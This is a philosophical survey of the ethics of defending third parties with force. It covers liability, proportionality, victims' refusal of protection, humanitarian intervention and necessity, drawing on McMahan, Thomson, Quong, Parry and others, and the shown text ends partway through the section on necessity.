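# Defending Others and Using Force Early: The Ethics of Third-Party Defense and Prevention

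## What can justify harming one person to protect another?

Other-defense is the use of force by a third party to protect a victim from someone else's attack. Examples include a passer-by tackling a mugger and a state sending troops to stop a massacre abroad. Law and common morality both permit some other-defense, though strict pacifists think it is always wrong. Philosophers disagree about why it is permissible. Their disagreement matters in practice because the reason for permitting force determines whom a defender may harm, how badly, and whether a third party may do everything the victim may do.

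Much of the debate relies on short invented cases, some of them absurd. These cases let a philosopher change one feature at a time and see whether the verdict changes.

### Rights that lapse and rights that give way

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) opens with a case called Murder, in which Attacker is trying to kill Victim because he is jealous of Victim's success. Victim can survive only by throwing a grenade that will kill Attacker. Almost everyone agrees that Victim may throw it, and most people would say the same of a stranger who had the grenade instead.

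This is harder to explain than it looks. People have weighty moral rights not to be killed, Attacker is a person, and the grenade saves no lives on balance because one person dies either way. The standard explanation is that Attacker has no right against being killed in these circumstances because he is responsible for an unjust threat, meaning a threat of harm to someone who has a right not to suffer it. This makes him liable, which means that killing him to stop the attack does not violate his rights. He has no complaint against Victim, nobody owes him or his heirs compensation, and he may not fight back.

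In *Self-Defense and the Problem of the Innocent Attacker*, Jeff McMahan (1994) considers a police officer who shoots at a murderer to prevent another murder. If causing harm, as the officer does, were enough to make a person lose his protection from being harmed, the murderer could justifiably shoot the officer in self-defense, which is plainly wrong.

Liability is also weaker than desert. McMahan (2005) explains in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* that if someone deserves to die, there is a reason to kill him even when nobody needs to die. Liability gives no such reason. It determines only who may be harmed when somebody must be, so Victim may not throw the grenade if a shouted warning would stop Attacker just as well.

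In Trolley, a case that goes back to Philippa Foot, a runaway trolley is heading for five people. Engineer, a bystander, can divert it onto a side-track, where it will kill Workman. Many people think she may do so. Workman has done nothing to lose his right not to be killed, but the five lives override it. Engineer has a lesser-evil justification, because she infringes the right of a person who is not liable in order to prevent a much greater harm. Workman's right still matters even when it is overridden. A small net benefit would not be enough to override it, and most writers hold that someone owes compensation for the harm. Judith Jarvis Thomson (1991), in *Self-Defense*, points out that much depends on the numbers. If the trolley were heading for one person, it would be wrong to turn it onto another, whether the person turning it was a stranger or the one in its path.

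*In defense of no one*, by Bowen and Goodrich, uses two tests that help distinguish liability from lesser-evil justifications where intuition is unclear. The first is whether the person harmed could claim compensation. The second is to imagine that the defender could prevent the bad outcome equally well by harming an uninvolved person to the same degree. If the harm were justified only as the lesser evil, there would be no reason to prefer one target over the other. If the defender clearly has to harm the wrongdoer rather than the uninvolved person, the wrongdoer is liable.

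Some cases seem to fit neither justification. Robert Nozick imagined one in which the wind blows Falling Person down a well where Victim is stuck at the bottom. Falling Person will survive the landing but crush Victim to death unless he vaporizes her first with a ray gun. Many people think it is permissible for him to fire. But Falling Person has not done anything, so it is hard to see how she could have lost her right not to be killed, and killing one person to save one is not a lesser evil.

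Jonathan Quong and several others conclude that there is a third kind of justification, an agent-relative prerogative, which permits people to give extra weight to their own interests or those of people close to them. In the Public Ethics Radio interview *Jon Quong on Self-Defense* (2012), Quong argues that morality has to leave people some room to value their own lives beyond their impersonal worth. On this view, Falling Person keeps her right, but Victim may infringe it. Falling Person may also shoot Victim if she has the means.

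A permission to give extra weight to one's own life might allow far too much. Thomson imagines a starving prisoner whose captors put a baby in the dungeon with him. He obviously may not eat it, however much extra weight he gives his own life. Quong responds with a distinction, borrowed from Warren Quinn, between harming people to remove them and harming them to exploit their presence. Vaporizing Falling Person only removes her, and Victim would have been fine had she never been there. Eating the baby, or grabbing a bystander as a shield, exploits a person whose presence is useful. Quong thinks such exploitation is so much worse that the prerogative does not cover it.

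That principle explains the baby case, but not every case involving a bystander. Thomson also describes someone who can escape a gunman only by running across a bridge that can hold only one person, when a man is already standing on it. Knocking him off does not exploit his body, and the runner would have been better off without him, yet it seems just as wrong. Quong extends the ban to using the space another person occupies. This gives the right verdict on the bridge, but it is fair to suspect that the principle is being adjusted to fit the verdicts.

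### What makes a person liable

In ordinary cases of defense, harming someone is justified mainly by that person's liability to be harmed, so we need to know what makes a person liable. The Murder case doesn't show this, because Attacker causes the threat, is responsible for it and is to blame for it. The three main accounts differ on Falling Person and on McMahan's Conscientious Driver. In the second case, Driver keeps his car in good order and drives carefully, but loses control in a freak accident. The car will kill Pedestrian unless she blows it up with him inside.

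| Account | Ground of liability | Murder | Conscientious Driver | Falling Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Being to blame for an unjust threat | Liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| Causal | Being about to violate the victim's right, with or without fault or agency | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Responsibility | Being morally responsible for an unjust threat, with or without blame | Liable | Liable | Not liable |

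The culpability account, which Kimberly Ferzan has defended, rests on the attractive idea that if somebody must suffer because of a wrong, it should be the person who culpably did it. McMahan's 1994 article gives an example in which this seems right. Two miners are trapped in a collapsed shaft with too little air for both to last until rescue. One learns that the other engineered the collapse to kill him and that the other has a small oxygen tank. The innocent miner may take the tank by force, even though the culpable one is no longer attacking him.

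Most people reject the account as a complete theory because it is too restrictive. Many think that Pedestrian may save herself even though Driver is not to blame for anything. A supporter of the account can reply that her permission comes from a prerogative, as Quong holds, but that would not justify a stranger in saving her. The account also has trouble with culpable people who pose no threat. Suppose a villain squeezes the trigger of a gun that, unknown to anyone, is empty. He is fully culpable but threatens no one. The account could be extended so that a culpable attempt makes him liable, but McMahan could find no principled place to stop after that. It might then also have to cover someone who would shoot if his gun were loaded, or someone who intends to kill next year. Where to stop becomes a pressing question once a defender wants to act early.

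Thomson reaches the causal account by removing features from a case one at a time and checking whether killing is still permissible. In the first case, a villain is trying to run you down in a truck, and you may blow him up. In the second, the driver is faultless because someone has injected him with a drug that drives him temporarily mad. She thinks you may still blow up the truck, so the driver's fault was not what made killing him permissible. In the third, a villain has pushed a man off a cliff above you. The man is not acting at all, but she thinks you may still deflect him to his death, so aggression is not necessary either.

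The only thing these cases all share is that the person will kill you unless you kill him. This can't fully explain why you may kill him, because when you defend yourself against a villain, you will also kill him unless he kills you, yet he is not permitted to shoot back. Thomson therefore adds that none of these people has a right to kill you, which means that you have a right that they not kill you. They would violate that right by killing you, even if they did so innocently. Since you can prevent the violation only by killing them, they lack a right that you not kill them.

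An obvious objection is that a boulder has no right to kill you either, and boulders do not violate rights. McMahan argues that a right constrains other people's conduct only when they exercise responsible agency, so a person hurtling through the air is no more subject to moral constraint than a rock. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that Falling Person, unlike a rock, is a moral agent who can have duties, and that people sometimes fail in their duties without exercising agency, as when someone forgets a lunch he promised to attend. This reply is only partial, because the forgetful friend could have written the date down, while Falling Person never had a chance to do anything.

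Helen Frowe's objection seems more damaging because it points to a conflict within Thomson's own view. Someone who maliciously blocks Victim's way out of a fire is surely liable to force. If neither fault nor agency matters to whether a right is violated, someone who blocks the exit by accident must be liable too. But Thomson, like nearly everyone, thinks it is wrong to kill innocent people who are merely in the way.

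McMahan's responsibility account takes a middle position. A person is liable if he is morally responsible, through action that lacks objective justification, for a threat of unjust harm. Driver meets this condition because he chose to drive for his own purposes, knowing that this carried a tiny risk to others, and that risk has come about. Someone must now suffer a harm that cannot be divided, and it is fairer for Driver to suffer it than for Pedestrian. Falling Person took no such risk. As Michael Otsuka argues, she is no more responsible for Victim's danger than a bystander would be, so killing her is as wrong as killing a bystander. McMahan (2018) confirms that she is not liable and that killing her cannot be justified as the lesser evil either, except perhaps where she would soon die anyway. Unless some prerogative permits Victim to kill her, he must therefore let himself be crushed.

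Many critics find Driver's responsibility too slight to justify killing him, since Pedestrian too could have stayed at home. McMahan concedes that the moral difference between them is slight, but holds that even a slight difference must be decisive when nothing else is. In another of his cases, a villain has secretly rigged a man's phone so that pressing "send" will set off a bomb. McMahan says that this caller is not liable, since using a phone is not the kind of act that carries risks to others. But using a phone does carry some risk of this, though far less than the risk of losing control of a car, and it is strange that liability should depend on the difference between two very small probabilities. McMahan also admits that an ambulance driver on the way to an accident seems a poor candidate for liability, and that no principled line separates the ambulance driver from someone taking a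 sick dog to the vet. Quong denies that careful drivers are liable at all, because they treat nobody as lacking rights.

McMahan does not rely much on Driver. He thinks most people's intuitions about the case are weak, and that a theory should guide intuition in such cases. That is reasonable, but it means the case gives the responsibility account little independent support.

All these accounts assume that a liable person threatens to wrong someone. Bowen and Goodrich challenged this assumption in 2025. In their example, Alma wrongly chooses a policy that will use up resources and make life much worse in several centuries, though still worth living. The people alive then would never have existed under the better policy, so it is hard to name anyone she has wronged. Bowen and Goodrich argue that she still could hardly demand compensation from people who used some force to stop her. They propose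 that liability requires only that a person would act impermissibly, all things considered. If they are right, force against a wrongdoer need not protect any particular victim's rights. When an identifiable victim is under attack, both views usually lead to the same conclusion.

### How much harm

There is a limit to how much harm a defender may do to a person who is liable to some harm. In the encyclopedia's case Slap, Angela is about to slap Victoria for spilling tomato juice on her carpet, and Victoria can prevent it only by killing Angela with a flamethrower. Angela is culpable and her threat is unjust, but Victoria must put up with the slap because death far exceeds the harm Angela is liable to. McMahan calls this limit narrow proportionality.

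Defensive force often harms bystanders too, and harm to them must meet a stricter standard. In Grenade, Andy attacks Victor, and the grenade that would stop Andy will also hurt Billy, an innocent bystander. The harms to Andy and Billy must be assessed separately, not added together and compared with the harm Victor faces. Harm to Andy falls under narrow proportionality, and Victor is probably permitted to do him more harm than Andy threatens. Harm to Billy falls under wide proportionality, which limits how much harm may be done to people who are not liable, given the good achieved. The good must exceed the harm to Billy by a wide margin, because his right is intact and only a lesser-evil justification could override it. How wide the margin must be is a general question about harming bystanders.

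The contrast is clearest when the number of people on each side differs. Killing someone in Billy's position is justified only if it saves several lives. But if a gang of twenty sets out to murder one person, many think the victim may kill all twenty if necessary to survive. Frances Kamm argues that a defender should compare the wrong with the harm to each wrongdoer separately, and that if no single comparison is out of proportion, the total harm isn't either. Others find it hard to accept that there is no limit on how many attackers may be killed, especially when the attackers have partial excuses, and they have proposed various ways to set one, none of them simple.

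McMahan thinks the amount of defensive force allowed depends partly on how blameworthy the person posing the threat is, because he treats liability as a matter of degree. If Pedestrian could save herself in a way that left both her and Driver with minor injuries, she might have to accept hers rather than kill him, but she would not owe a murderer that sacrifice. Quong disagrees and thinks the importance of the threatened right sets the limit. He imagines two muggers about to commit equally violent robberies, one with no excuse and the other under mild pressure from friends, and finds it odd that the first mugger's victim should be allowed to hit harder. Thomson's position is close to Quong's at the extremes. She thinks that a person may kill an aggressor to keep both legs but not to keep a hat, whether or not the aggressor is at fault. She leaves open that fault might matter in between, such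 as when the aggressor will take only a left foot.

### From the victim's permission to the rescuer's

Thomson holds that self-defense and other-defense go "hand in hand". If a victim may kill an aggressor, a third party may do so on the victim's behalf, and the aggressor may not resist either of them. On her account, the killing is justified because the aggressor will otherwise violate a right, and this fact is impersonal, so anyone can act on it. She allows one exception, based on autonomy, which is that a rescuer can be at fault for intervening in a fight that the victim would rather handle alone. This raises the separate question of victims who refuse help.

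This is convincing for Attacker in Murder, and the culpability and responsibility accounts support it equally well. If he has no right against Victim using a grenade to stop him, it is hard to see how he could have a right against a stranger doing the same.

A prerogative to favor one's own life can permit self-defense without permitting the defense of others. If Victim may kill Falling Person only because his own life counts for more with him, a stranger at the top of the well has no such reason, since to the stranger these are two innocent people, one of whom will die. The accounts therefore differ on what a would-be rescuer may do. On Thomson's view, the stranger may kill Falling Person. On McMahan's, nobody may. On Quong's, Victim may, but an unrelated third party may not.

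Thomson rejects the idea of such a prerogative. If what counts is that *my* life is at stake, she asks, why may I kill only people who would otherwise kill me? And whatever I may do to save my own life, I may surely do to save someone I love. Defenders of prerogatives accept this and extend them to loved ones. Thomson objects that no one else might then be permitted to defend a man, merely because he is too boring for anyone to love.

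The joke about the bore is weaker than it seems. Strangers may defend him against a murderer as they may defend anyone else, because anyone may act on the murderer's liability. He is worse off only when the threat comes from someone innocent, and it is not absurd for strangers to hesitate to take sides then. Thomson's question about where the permission stops is harder, and the problem of the man on the bridge suggests that her opponents have not fully answered it.

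Perhaps outsiders should stay out of some conflicts even where no prerogative in the usual sense is involved. McMahan describes a pilot in a just war who is about to bomb a military site. The blast will kill some civilians across a neutral border, but too few to make the raid unjustified. The civilians have an anti-aircraft gun. McMahan thinks that they may shoot the pilot down, since his bomb would wrong them, and that he may fire on them first, since his justified action has not made him liable. Third parties must remain neutral, because joining either side would mean killing someone who acts with justification. Frowe is less permissive about a similar conflict. She argues that if Engineer is right to divert the trolley, Workman may not kill Engineer to stop it.

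The permissions can also differ simply because victim and rescuer rarely have the same options. *Necessity and Other-Defence* gives a variant of Conscientious Driver in which Pedestrian still has only her explosive, but Rescuer can and will press a button that raises spikes in the road, stopping the car and only injuring Driver. Killing Driver is now unnecessary, so Pedestrian may not do it, even if Driver is liable. Conversely, a victim at close quarters may be able to stop an attacker with a shove when a rescuer across the street has only a rifle, or the rescuer's shot may endanger a crowd that the victim's would miss. According to *Necessity and Other-Defence*, both permissions rest on the victim's right not to suffer the harm, but neither follows from the other, because each agent must satisfy necessity and proportionality in their own circumstances.

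What each of them knows also matters. If Pedestrian cannot tell that Rescuer is about to press the button, blowing up the car is permissible relative to her evidence but impermissible relative to the facts.

A rescuer may have less freedom than a victim in one respect: victims may usually decline to defend themselves, but a bystander who could stop a murder with little sacrifice is plausibly required to do it, at least when the attacker is culpable. Thomson thinks that a third party may choose to do nothing when the threat comes from someone faultless. Most writers who have considered the case of Engineer, who can save five people by turning a trolley toward Workman, say that she need not turn it, because nobody can be obliged to kill an innocent man. Frowe replies that if killing Workman is justified and requires no sacrifice from Engineer, the ordinary duty to rescue applies to her and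 she has to save the five.

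## May a defender protect someone who refuses protection?

Thomson held that a rescuer may do whatever the victim may do, except when the victim would rather handle the fight alone. Other philosophers have turned this exception into a general condition on defending others. The simplest version, that a third party may use force only if the victim consents, is too strict because it would forbid anyone to defend a person attacked in her sleep. Parry (2017), in *Defensive Harm, Consent, and Intervention*, therefore requires only that the victim has not validly refused. This condition is usually called the consent requirement, which is slightly misleading because it allows the defense of victims who have said nothing.

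In Parry's central example, a man is riding in an elevator when an aggressor who hates him begins to saw through the cable. A passer-by could shoot the aggressor with a rifle, but the man is deeply committed to non-violence and refuses her help. Many people think that she must not shoot, even though the aggressor is fully liable and the victim could permissibly have killed him. On this view, the victim has a permission that the rescuer lacks, and the difference does not depend on an appeal to a prerogative.

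Refusing rescue is different from agreeing to be harmed. A boxer waives his right not to be punched, so his opponent poses no unjust threat and there is nothing to defend him from. The man in the elevator has not waived his right not to be attacked, so the attack is no less wrong because he refuses help.

### Three explanations

Cécile Fabre argues that at first only the victim has the right to use force against an attacker. A rescuer acquires that right when the victim transfers it, and a victim who refuses help has kept it. This conflicts with Thomson's claim that anyone may act on the fact that an attacker is about to violate a right. It also fits awkwardly with the case of the sleeping victim, who has not transferred anything. Presumably we have to assume a transfer, but then it is hard to see how a transfer differs from the absence of a refusal.

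As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes David Clark's *Refusing Protection* (2023), the attacker is liable because of the victim's rights, so she can restore his right not to be harmed by refusing protection. A rescuer who shot him anyway would then wrong him as well as ignoring the victim. Some readers will find it strange that a murderer could regain this right because his victim has scruples about being defended. Clark's account also depends on the victim's rights being the source of liability. If Bowen and Goodrich are right that people can be liable without wronging anyone, the victim may be unable to cancel some of the attacker's liability.

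Parry holds that the attacker remains liable even when the victim refuses protection. But liability alone is no reason to kill anyone, so a rescuer also needs a positive reason, which is normally the good that the killing will do for the victim. Parry argues that people control whether others may appeal to their good, much as they control the use of their bodies and property. He calls this the Power of Prudential Exclusion. Once the man in the elevator refuses, the passer-by may no longer count his survival as a reason to shoot, and her other reasons are too weak to justify killing the attacker.

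A longer draft of *Defensive Harm, Consent, and Intervention* supports this with a pair of hospital cases. In one, Bob will die unless he breathes a medicinal gas that his religion forbids. A doctor who pumps it into his room against his will clearly wrongs him. In the other, Bob has only a slipped disc, but Dave, in the next bed, wants the gas to avoid a lifelong debilitating condition, and there is no time to treat him separately. It may well be permissible to release the gas, though Bob will breathe it too. The intrusion on Bob is the same in both cases, yet it seems easier to justify in the second, where the benefit is smaller. Parry's explanation is that Bob can rule out his own good as a justification, but not Dave's. The cases support a power of this kind, although someone could accept it in medicine and still doubt that it applies to preventing murder.

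### Reasons to intervene anyway

Seth Lazar objects that a person's life is valuable from everyone's point of view, and that its owner cannot change this just by saying so. Any third party who can save it therefore has a reason to, and may. Parry accepts that the life keeps its value but denies that this settles who decides whether to protect it. A painting's owner decides what happens to it even if it is valuable to everyone. Lazar's argument also seems to justify forcing a blood transfusion on a competent patient who refuses one for religious reasons. Forcing the transfusion should be easier to defend than shooting the aggressor, because it kills nobody, yet most people think it plainly wrong. Lazar needs to explain why shooting the aggressor would be permissible if the transfusion is not.

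Other skeptics appeal to reasons unrelated to the victim's good, such as the thought that wrongdoing may be bad in itself or bad for the wrongdoer. Brownlee (2020), in *Acting Defensively for the Sake of Our Attacker*, argues that when a bystander can stop an unjustified attack with non-debilitating force, she has a duty to do so for the attacker's sake as well as the victim's. Stronger considerations can outweigh this duty, but the victim cannot waive it, because it rests on the attacker's own right to assistance.

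Parry replies that reasons to prevent injustice are real but too weak to justify killing. In his case Rock Rescue, the wind has blown a rock off a cliff, and it will kill one person and break another's leg. A villain has pushed a second rock, which will kill a third person. Betty can vaporize only one of the rocks. If preventing injustice mattered enough to justify killing, she should presumably stop the villain's rock, but it seems clear that she should stop the first rock, which would also prevent the broken leg.

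This is less conclusive than it looks. The villain has already pushed his rock, so Betty can prevent the harm but not the wrongful act, whereas the aggressor in the elevator case is still sawing. Frances Kamm suggests that stopping the act may matter more. Parry answers that Betty's choice would then depend on whether she could instead destroy the stick the villain is about to use to push the rock, which seems irrelevant. He also imagines that an enemy has poisoned the patient who refuses a transfusion. Treating the patient would then prevent a murder, but Parry thinks this hardly makes the treatment easier to justify. He reports that one of the journal's editors was less sure.

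The two sides disagree less about minor force. If a rescuer can prevent a murder by spraining the attacker's wrist, Parry allows that she may do so over the victim's objection, because the value of preventing injustice, or of sparing the attacker from becoming a murderer, could justify that much force. Brownlee's argument also concerns non-debilitating force. The remaining dispute is whether a rescuer may kill or maim to defend someone who refuses protection. Fabre thinks one victim's refusal would matter little if the attacker will go on to attack other people.

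### Which refusals count

Parry stipulates that the man in the elevator is rational, well informed and free from coercion. If a victim's refusal fails any of these conditions, the ordinary case for defending her still stands. A delirious victim may not be competent to refuse. A victim who waves off help because she thinks the attacker's gun is a toy has not made a decision about the danger she is in. If a victim refuses because the attacker has threatened to hurt her children, a rescuer who obeys her is doing what the attacker forced her to ask.

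It is harder to say whether a victim's motives for refusing matter. Some philosophers would disregard a refusal made for immoral, trivial or silly reasons, and Parry's requirement is compatible with that. Bowen (2021), in *Humanitarian Intervention, Other-Defense, and Consent*, doubts that such refusals can be disregarded. If a man promises his partner that nobody else will touch him and then lets someone do so, he wrongs his partner, but his consent is still valid. Bowen thinks a refusal is likewise usually valid even if the victim is wrong to make it.

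A rescuer who cannot ask the victim has to presume her answer. Bowen describes an attacker who is 99 percent likely to paralyze a woman from the waist down unless a rescuer shoots him, but there is a 5 percent chance that the shot will cause her to lose the use of an arm. If she is unconscious, the rescuer may shoot, provided that this is expected to spare her a serious harm and there is no evidence that she would refuse. Doctors treat unconscious patients on a similar basis, and in both cases the person's earlier instructions count. Being asleep does not make it permissible to defend a known pacifist. If the woman is awake and competently refuses, Bowen thinks the rescuer must not shoot, even though taking the risk is clearly in her interest.

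### When victims disagree

Most large-scale violence threatens many people, who rarely agree on whether they want to be defended. Letting the majority decide gives the wrong answer in a case called Abuse, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts from Andrew Altman and Christopher Wellman. Your alcoholic neighbor is beating his five adult children, and you can rescue them by using force against him. Four competently refuse and one asks for help. Most people think you may intervene, because the four have no authority to give up their sibling's protection. Altman and Wellman make the same point by imagining that the Confederacy had won its independence and kept slavery. They find it implausible that the North would be justified in invading to end slavery only if most of the slaves welcomed the invasion.

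McMahan and Frowe, among others, conclude that consent hardly matters when a defender protects a group, since it is enough that one victim is willing to be defended. Any large population includes young children, who cannot validly refuse defense, so this condition will almost always be met.

Parry agrees about Abuse but thinks the conclusion is hasty. The benefit to one child is enough to justify the force used on the father, so it does not matter that the other four have refused to have theirs counted. The refusals do matter in Elevator, where an aggressor is sawing through the cable of an elevator with five people in it and can be stopped only with a grenade that will also kill a bystander. Suppose that it is proportionate to kill one bystander as a side effect of saving five people, but not of saving four. If four of the five refuse, the rescuer may count only the fifth. Killing the bystander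 would then be disproportionate, so she must not throw the grenade.

Parry calls the resulting principle the Proportionate Consent Requirement. Defending a group is justified only if the benefits to the members who have not refused justify all the harm the defense will cause. One can apply it by imagining that the refusers do not exist and asking whether it would be permissible to cause the same harm to innocent people for the sake of those who remain.

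Whether the rescue is permissible therefore depends on the number of willing victims, whatever share of the group they make up. If it always takes five lives saved to justify one bystander's death, a rescue that kills *b* bystanders needs at least 5*b* willing victims. In a group of a hundred victims, ninety-five may refuse without making the rescue wrong if it kills one bystander. If it kills ten, at least fifty victims must be willing. In Elevator, all the victims must be willing.

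This looks worse than majority rule in one respect. Suppose four people in the elevator beg for help and only the fifth, Rafi, refuses. His refusal brings the number below five, so the rescuer must let all of them die. One could argue that his refusal should not count because he has a duty to consent, since people must rescue others when doing so requires little sacrifice.

Parry denies that Rafi has even a reason to consent. He compares Rafi with Barry, who is crossing a trolley track when a trolley is heading for four people further up the line. A rescuer could divert the trolley, killing a bystander, but this would be justified only if it saved at least five people. Barry could become the fifth by staying on the track. It would be bizarre to think that he has a reason to stay, or to lay a sleeping stranger there instead. The claims of the four have already been weighed against the bystander's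 right not to be killed, and they were not strong enough. Using them again as a reason to put a fifth person in danger would count them twice.

The double-counting point is a good one, but Parry's argument does not fully address a difference between Barry and Rafi. Only four people are in danger once Barry steps off the track, whereas five are still about to die after Rafi refuses. Rafi's refusal takes his death out of the calculation without preventing it, and the dispute is about whether he may do that when other people's lives depend on it. Parry's principle also rests on his own explanation of why refusal matters, so those who prefer Fabre's or Clark's have no particular reason to accept it. Still, the veto is narrower than it first appears, because a single refusal is decisive only when the rescue will harm innocent people and was barely proportionate to begin with.

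### Humanitarian intervention

Wars of humanitarian intervention, which outside states fight to protect people from serious abuses in their own country, almost always harm innocent people, so the victims' refusals could matter a great deal. Renzo (2020) notes in *Revolution and Intervention* that theorists who require that victims not refuse intervention want to respect individuals' decisions, rather than the self-determination of the political community. A government's objection to being invaded therefore doesn't count as a refusal by its victims.

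Skeptics such as McMahan accept consent as evidence of whether an intervention is justified, because local people know the risks better than foreign governments do and an intervention they oppose is less likely to succeed. Bowen thinks refusal matters in itself. People living under a tyrant may have poor but fairly stable lives, while an invasion could destroy their cities and turn them into refugees. Two of them could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether the risk is worth taking, and it seems wrong for an intervener to decide that for both.

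Bowen accepts Parry's claim that refusers exclude their own good from consideration, but denies that we can treat them as if they did not exist, because they keep their rights against being put at risk. Suppose an attacker will almost certainly paralyze five people unless a rescuer shoots him, and shooting him exposes the five to a 10 percent chance of death. Three of them refuse. If we leave those three out, as we would under Parry's test, two willing people remain and the rescue looks permissible. On Bowen's view, the rescuer would be imposing a 10 percent risk of death on three unwilling people to save two others from paralysis, which he thinks is too much. If the risk were trivial, the rescue could go ahead despite the three refusals. Parry explicitly set aside risks to the victims, so Bowen's argument is more an extension of his account than a refutation, but any account of real wars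 needs that extension.

Refusal also affects how an intervener may fight. McMahan holds that soldiers may sometimes reduce their own risk by shifting some of it onto the civilians they are rescuing. If a regime is about to kill fifty of a hundred hostages, and storming the building will kill five, each hostage's chance of survival rises from 50 to 95 percent, so none of them seems to have grounds for complaint. Bowen replies that those who refused do, because they said they would rather the soldiers stayed away. In his example, 80 percent of the persecuted civilians, mostly in the cities, welcome an intervention, and 20 percent, mostly in the mountains, reject it. He concludes that pilots may fly high over the cities to avoid anti-aircraft fire, although their bombs will then kill more civilians, but must fly as low over the mountains as they would over a neutral country.

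This gives people an incentive to refuse, since those who expect the intervention to happen anyway can benefit from it at lower risk. Bowen agrees that refusing for this reason is wrong but thinks the refusal still counts, just as a vote cast for a bad reason does. The greater practical difficulty is finding out who has refused. A regime that punishes people for welcoming an invasion can pressure many of them into refusing publicly. Since coerced refusals are not valid, interveners may have to presume what many of the victims want.

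## When is defensive force necessary?

Even when the attacker is liable and the victim welcomes help, a defender must not use more force than she needs. People usually say that she must use the least harmful means that will stop the attack. If she can save a life either by killing the attacker or by breaking his leg, she must break his leg.

The case Ledge, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows that this can't be quite right. Victim can save his life either by pushing Villain, his culpable attacker, off a ledge, which will break Villain's leg, or by jumping off himself, which will break his own arm. Jumping is less harmful, but it seems that Victim may push. McMahan, in *The Limits of Self-Defense*, describes a victim who can stop a murderer either by breaking his arm or in a way that leaves him unharmed but breaks a bystander's finger. Breaking the finger does less harm, but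 she must still break the murderer's arm instead.

### Weighing harms and chances

Lazar (2012), in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, and McMahan independently concluded that harm to a liable person should count for less than the same harm to anyone else. On this view, a defender should minimize what Lazar calls morally weighted harm. In Ledge, if a broken leg is twice as bad as a broken arm, pushing Villain causes less morally weighted harm as long as harm to him counts for less than half as much as harm to Victim.

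Means of defense also differ in how likely they are to work. Lazar thinks a defender should compare his options in pairs and ask whether the extra protection from the more harmful one justifies the extra harm. In his example, a defender can shoot an attacker dead, with a 0.9 chance of saving himself, or disarm her and break her rib, with a 0.5 chance. Lazar rejects a rule requiring the gentlest method that might work, because the defender would then have to try disarming her even if the chance were only 0.1. He also rejects a rule always allowing the most effective proportionate method, because the defender could then kill her merely to raise his chance from 0.85 to 0.9.

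Hurka (2008), in *Proportionality and Necessity*, had already proposed a similar test for war. A state should compare fighting with an alternative such as diplomacy and ask whether the additional benefits of fighting justify the additional harms. Diplomacy also has risks, since it may fail and give an aggressor time to arm.

To illustrate such a comparison, suppose that death counts as 100 units of harm and a broken arm as 5. A defender can kill the attacker, which saves the victim with probability 0.9, or break his arm, which saves her with probability 0.7. Each option's score is the expected harm to the victim plus the discounted harm to the attacker, which is his harm multiplied by a discount factor. The option with the lower score is better.

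| | Kill the attacker | Break his arm |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to the victim | 10 | 30 |
| Harm to the attacker, before discounting | 100 | 5 |
| Score at a factor of 0.1 | 10 + 10 = 20 | 30 + 0.5 = 30.5 |
| Score at a factor of 0.3 | 10 + 30 = 40 | 30 + 1.5 = 31.5 |

The verdict depends on both the factor and the chances of success. Compared with breaking the attacker's arm, killing him spares the victim 20 units of expected harm but does 95 more units of harm to the attacker, so it is the better option only if the factor is below 20/95, or about 0.21. If breaking his arm had only a 10% chance of working, killing him would be better at any factor up to about 0.84. If it had an 85% chance, killing him would be better only at factors below about 0.05.

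Nobody knows how to measure the factor, and Lazar uses numbers only as illustrations. McMahan instead sets aside the option of submitting, assumes the victim will otherwise use the less harmful defense, and asks whether the more harmful one would be proportionate to the extra harm it prevents. Suppose a victim can kill a would-be murderer and escape unhurt, or incapacitate him harmlessly and suffer a painful bruise. Killing him would spare her only the bruise, so it is plainly disproportionate. If incapacitating him would instead leave her with two broken legs, killing him may well be proportionate, and then it is also necessary. McMahan adds that she could still choose to accept the broken legs. He suspects that a third party with a duty to defend her could not make that choice for her, at least if neither option was worse for him than the other.

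This method still requires judgment, but people have firmer views about killing to avoid a bruise than about discount factors. It also suggests that no single factor will fit every attacker. In McMahan's case Paraplegia, a man's barely culpable negligence is about to paralyze Victim. She can avoid this for certain by killing him, or with a probability of 99.9 percent without harming him. McMahan thinks that killing him to eliminate the remaining 0.1 percent risk is unnecessary, partly because he is only slightly culpable.

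A defender who is unsure whether her target is liable must also give more weight to harming the target. If harm to a liable attacker counts for a tenth as much as harm to an innocent person, and there is an even chance that the target is innocent, harm to the target should count for 0.55 as much. Lazar argues that soldiers are usually in this position, because they seldom know whether the threat they are fighting is unjust or how much each enemy soldier contributes to it. The standard for individual self-defense would then rule out most killing in war. He infers that necessity must be less strict in war, whereas McMahan holds that the principle is the same and only harder to apply.

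Whether force is necessary depends only on the options the defender actually has. An expert might knock an attacker out with a harmless karate chop, but that doesn't make more harmful force unnecessary for someone who has never learned karate. Lazar points out that whenever a defender can shoot an attacker dead, some other shot would almost always have disabled the attacker without killing her. If options the defender doesn't know about counted, lethal defense would hardly ever be necessary. Lazar therefore judges necessity by the evidence available to the defender.

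Proportionality doesn't depend on the available options in the same way. Lazar imagines a defender whose foot is on a pressure pad while an attacker is about to break his wrist. If he keeps his foot there, a dart will kill the attacker, and if he lifts it, another dart will put her in the hospital for a year. Lifting his foot is the less harmful option, so it satisfies necessity, but a year in the hospital is still out of proportion to a broken wrist. Lazar thinks the defender should lift his foot as the lesser evil, but that doing so isn't justified self-defense.

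### Does unnecessary force wrong the attacker?

In a case called Jump, Gunman chases Victim to the edge of a cliff, trying to kill him. Gunman doesn't know that Victim has a parachute and can jump to safety at little risk. Victim also has a gun. Philosophers agree that Victim should jump, but disagree about whether shooting Gunman instead would wrong him. If it would, Gunman may have some claim to compensation and some right to resist, and third parties may have a reason to protect him.

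Internalists think that Victim would wrong Gunman, because a person can be liable only to necessary harm. McMahan argues that liability applies only when somebody has to suffer harm, and nobody has to if Victim can jump. He also describes a woman with one bullet who waits until her attacker's legs line up so that she can shoot him through both, though hitting one leg would have been enough to stop him. If she had two bullets and shot his other leg after the first shot stopped him, she would clearly wrong him. It is hard to see why doing the same damage with one bullet should be different.

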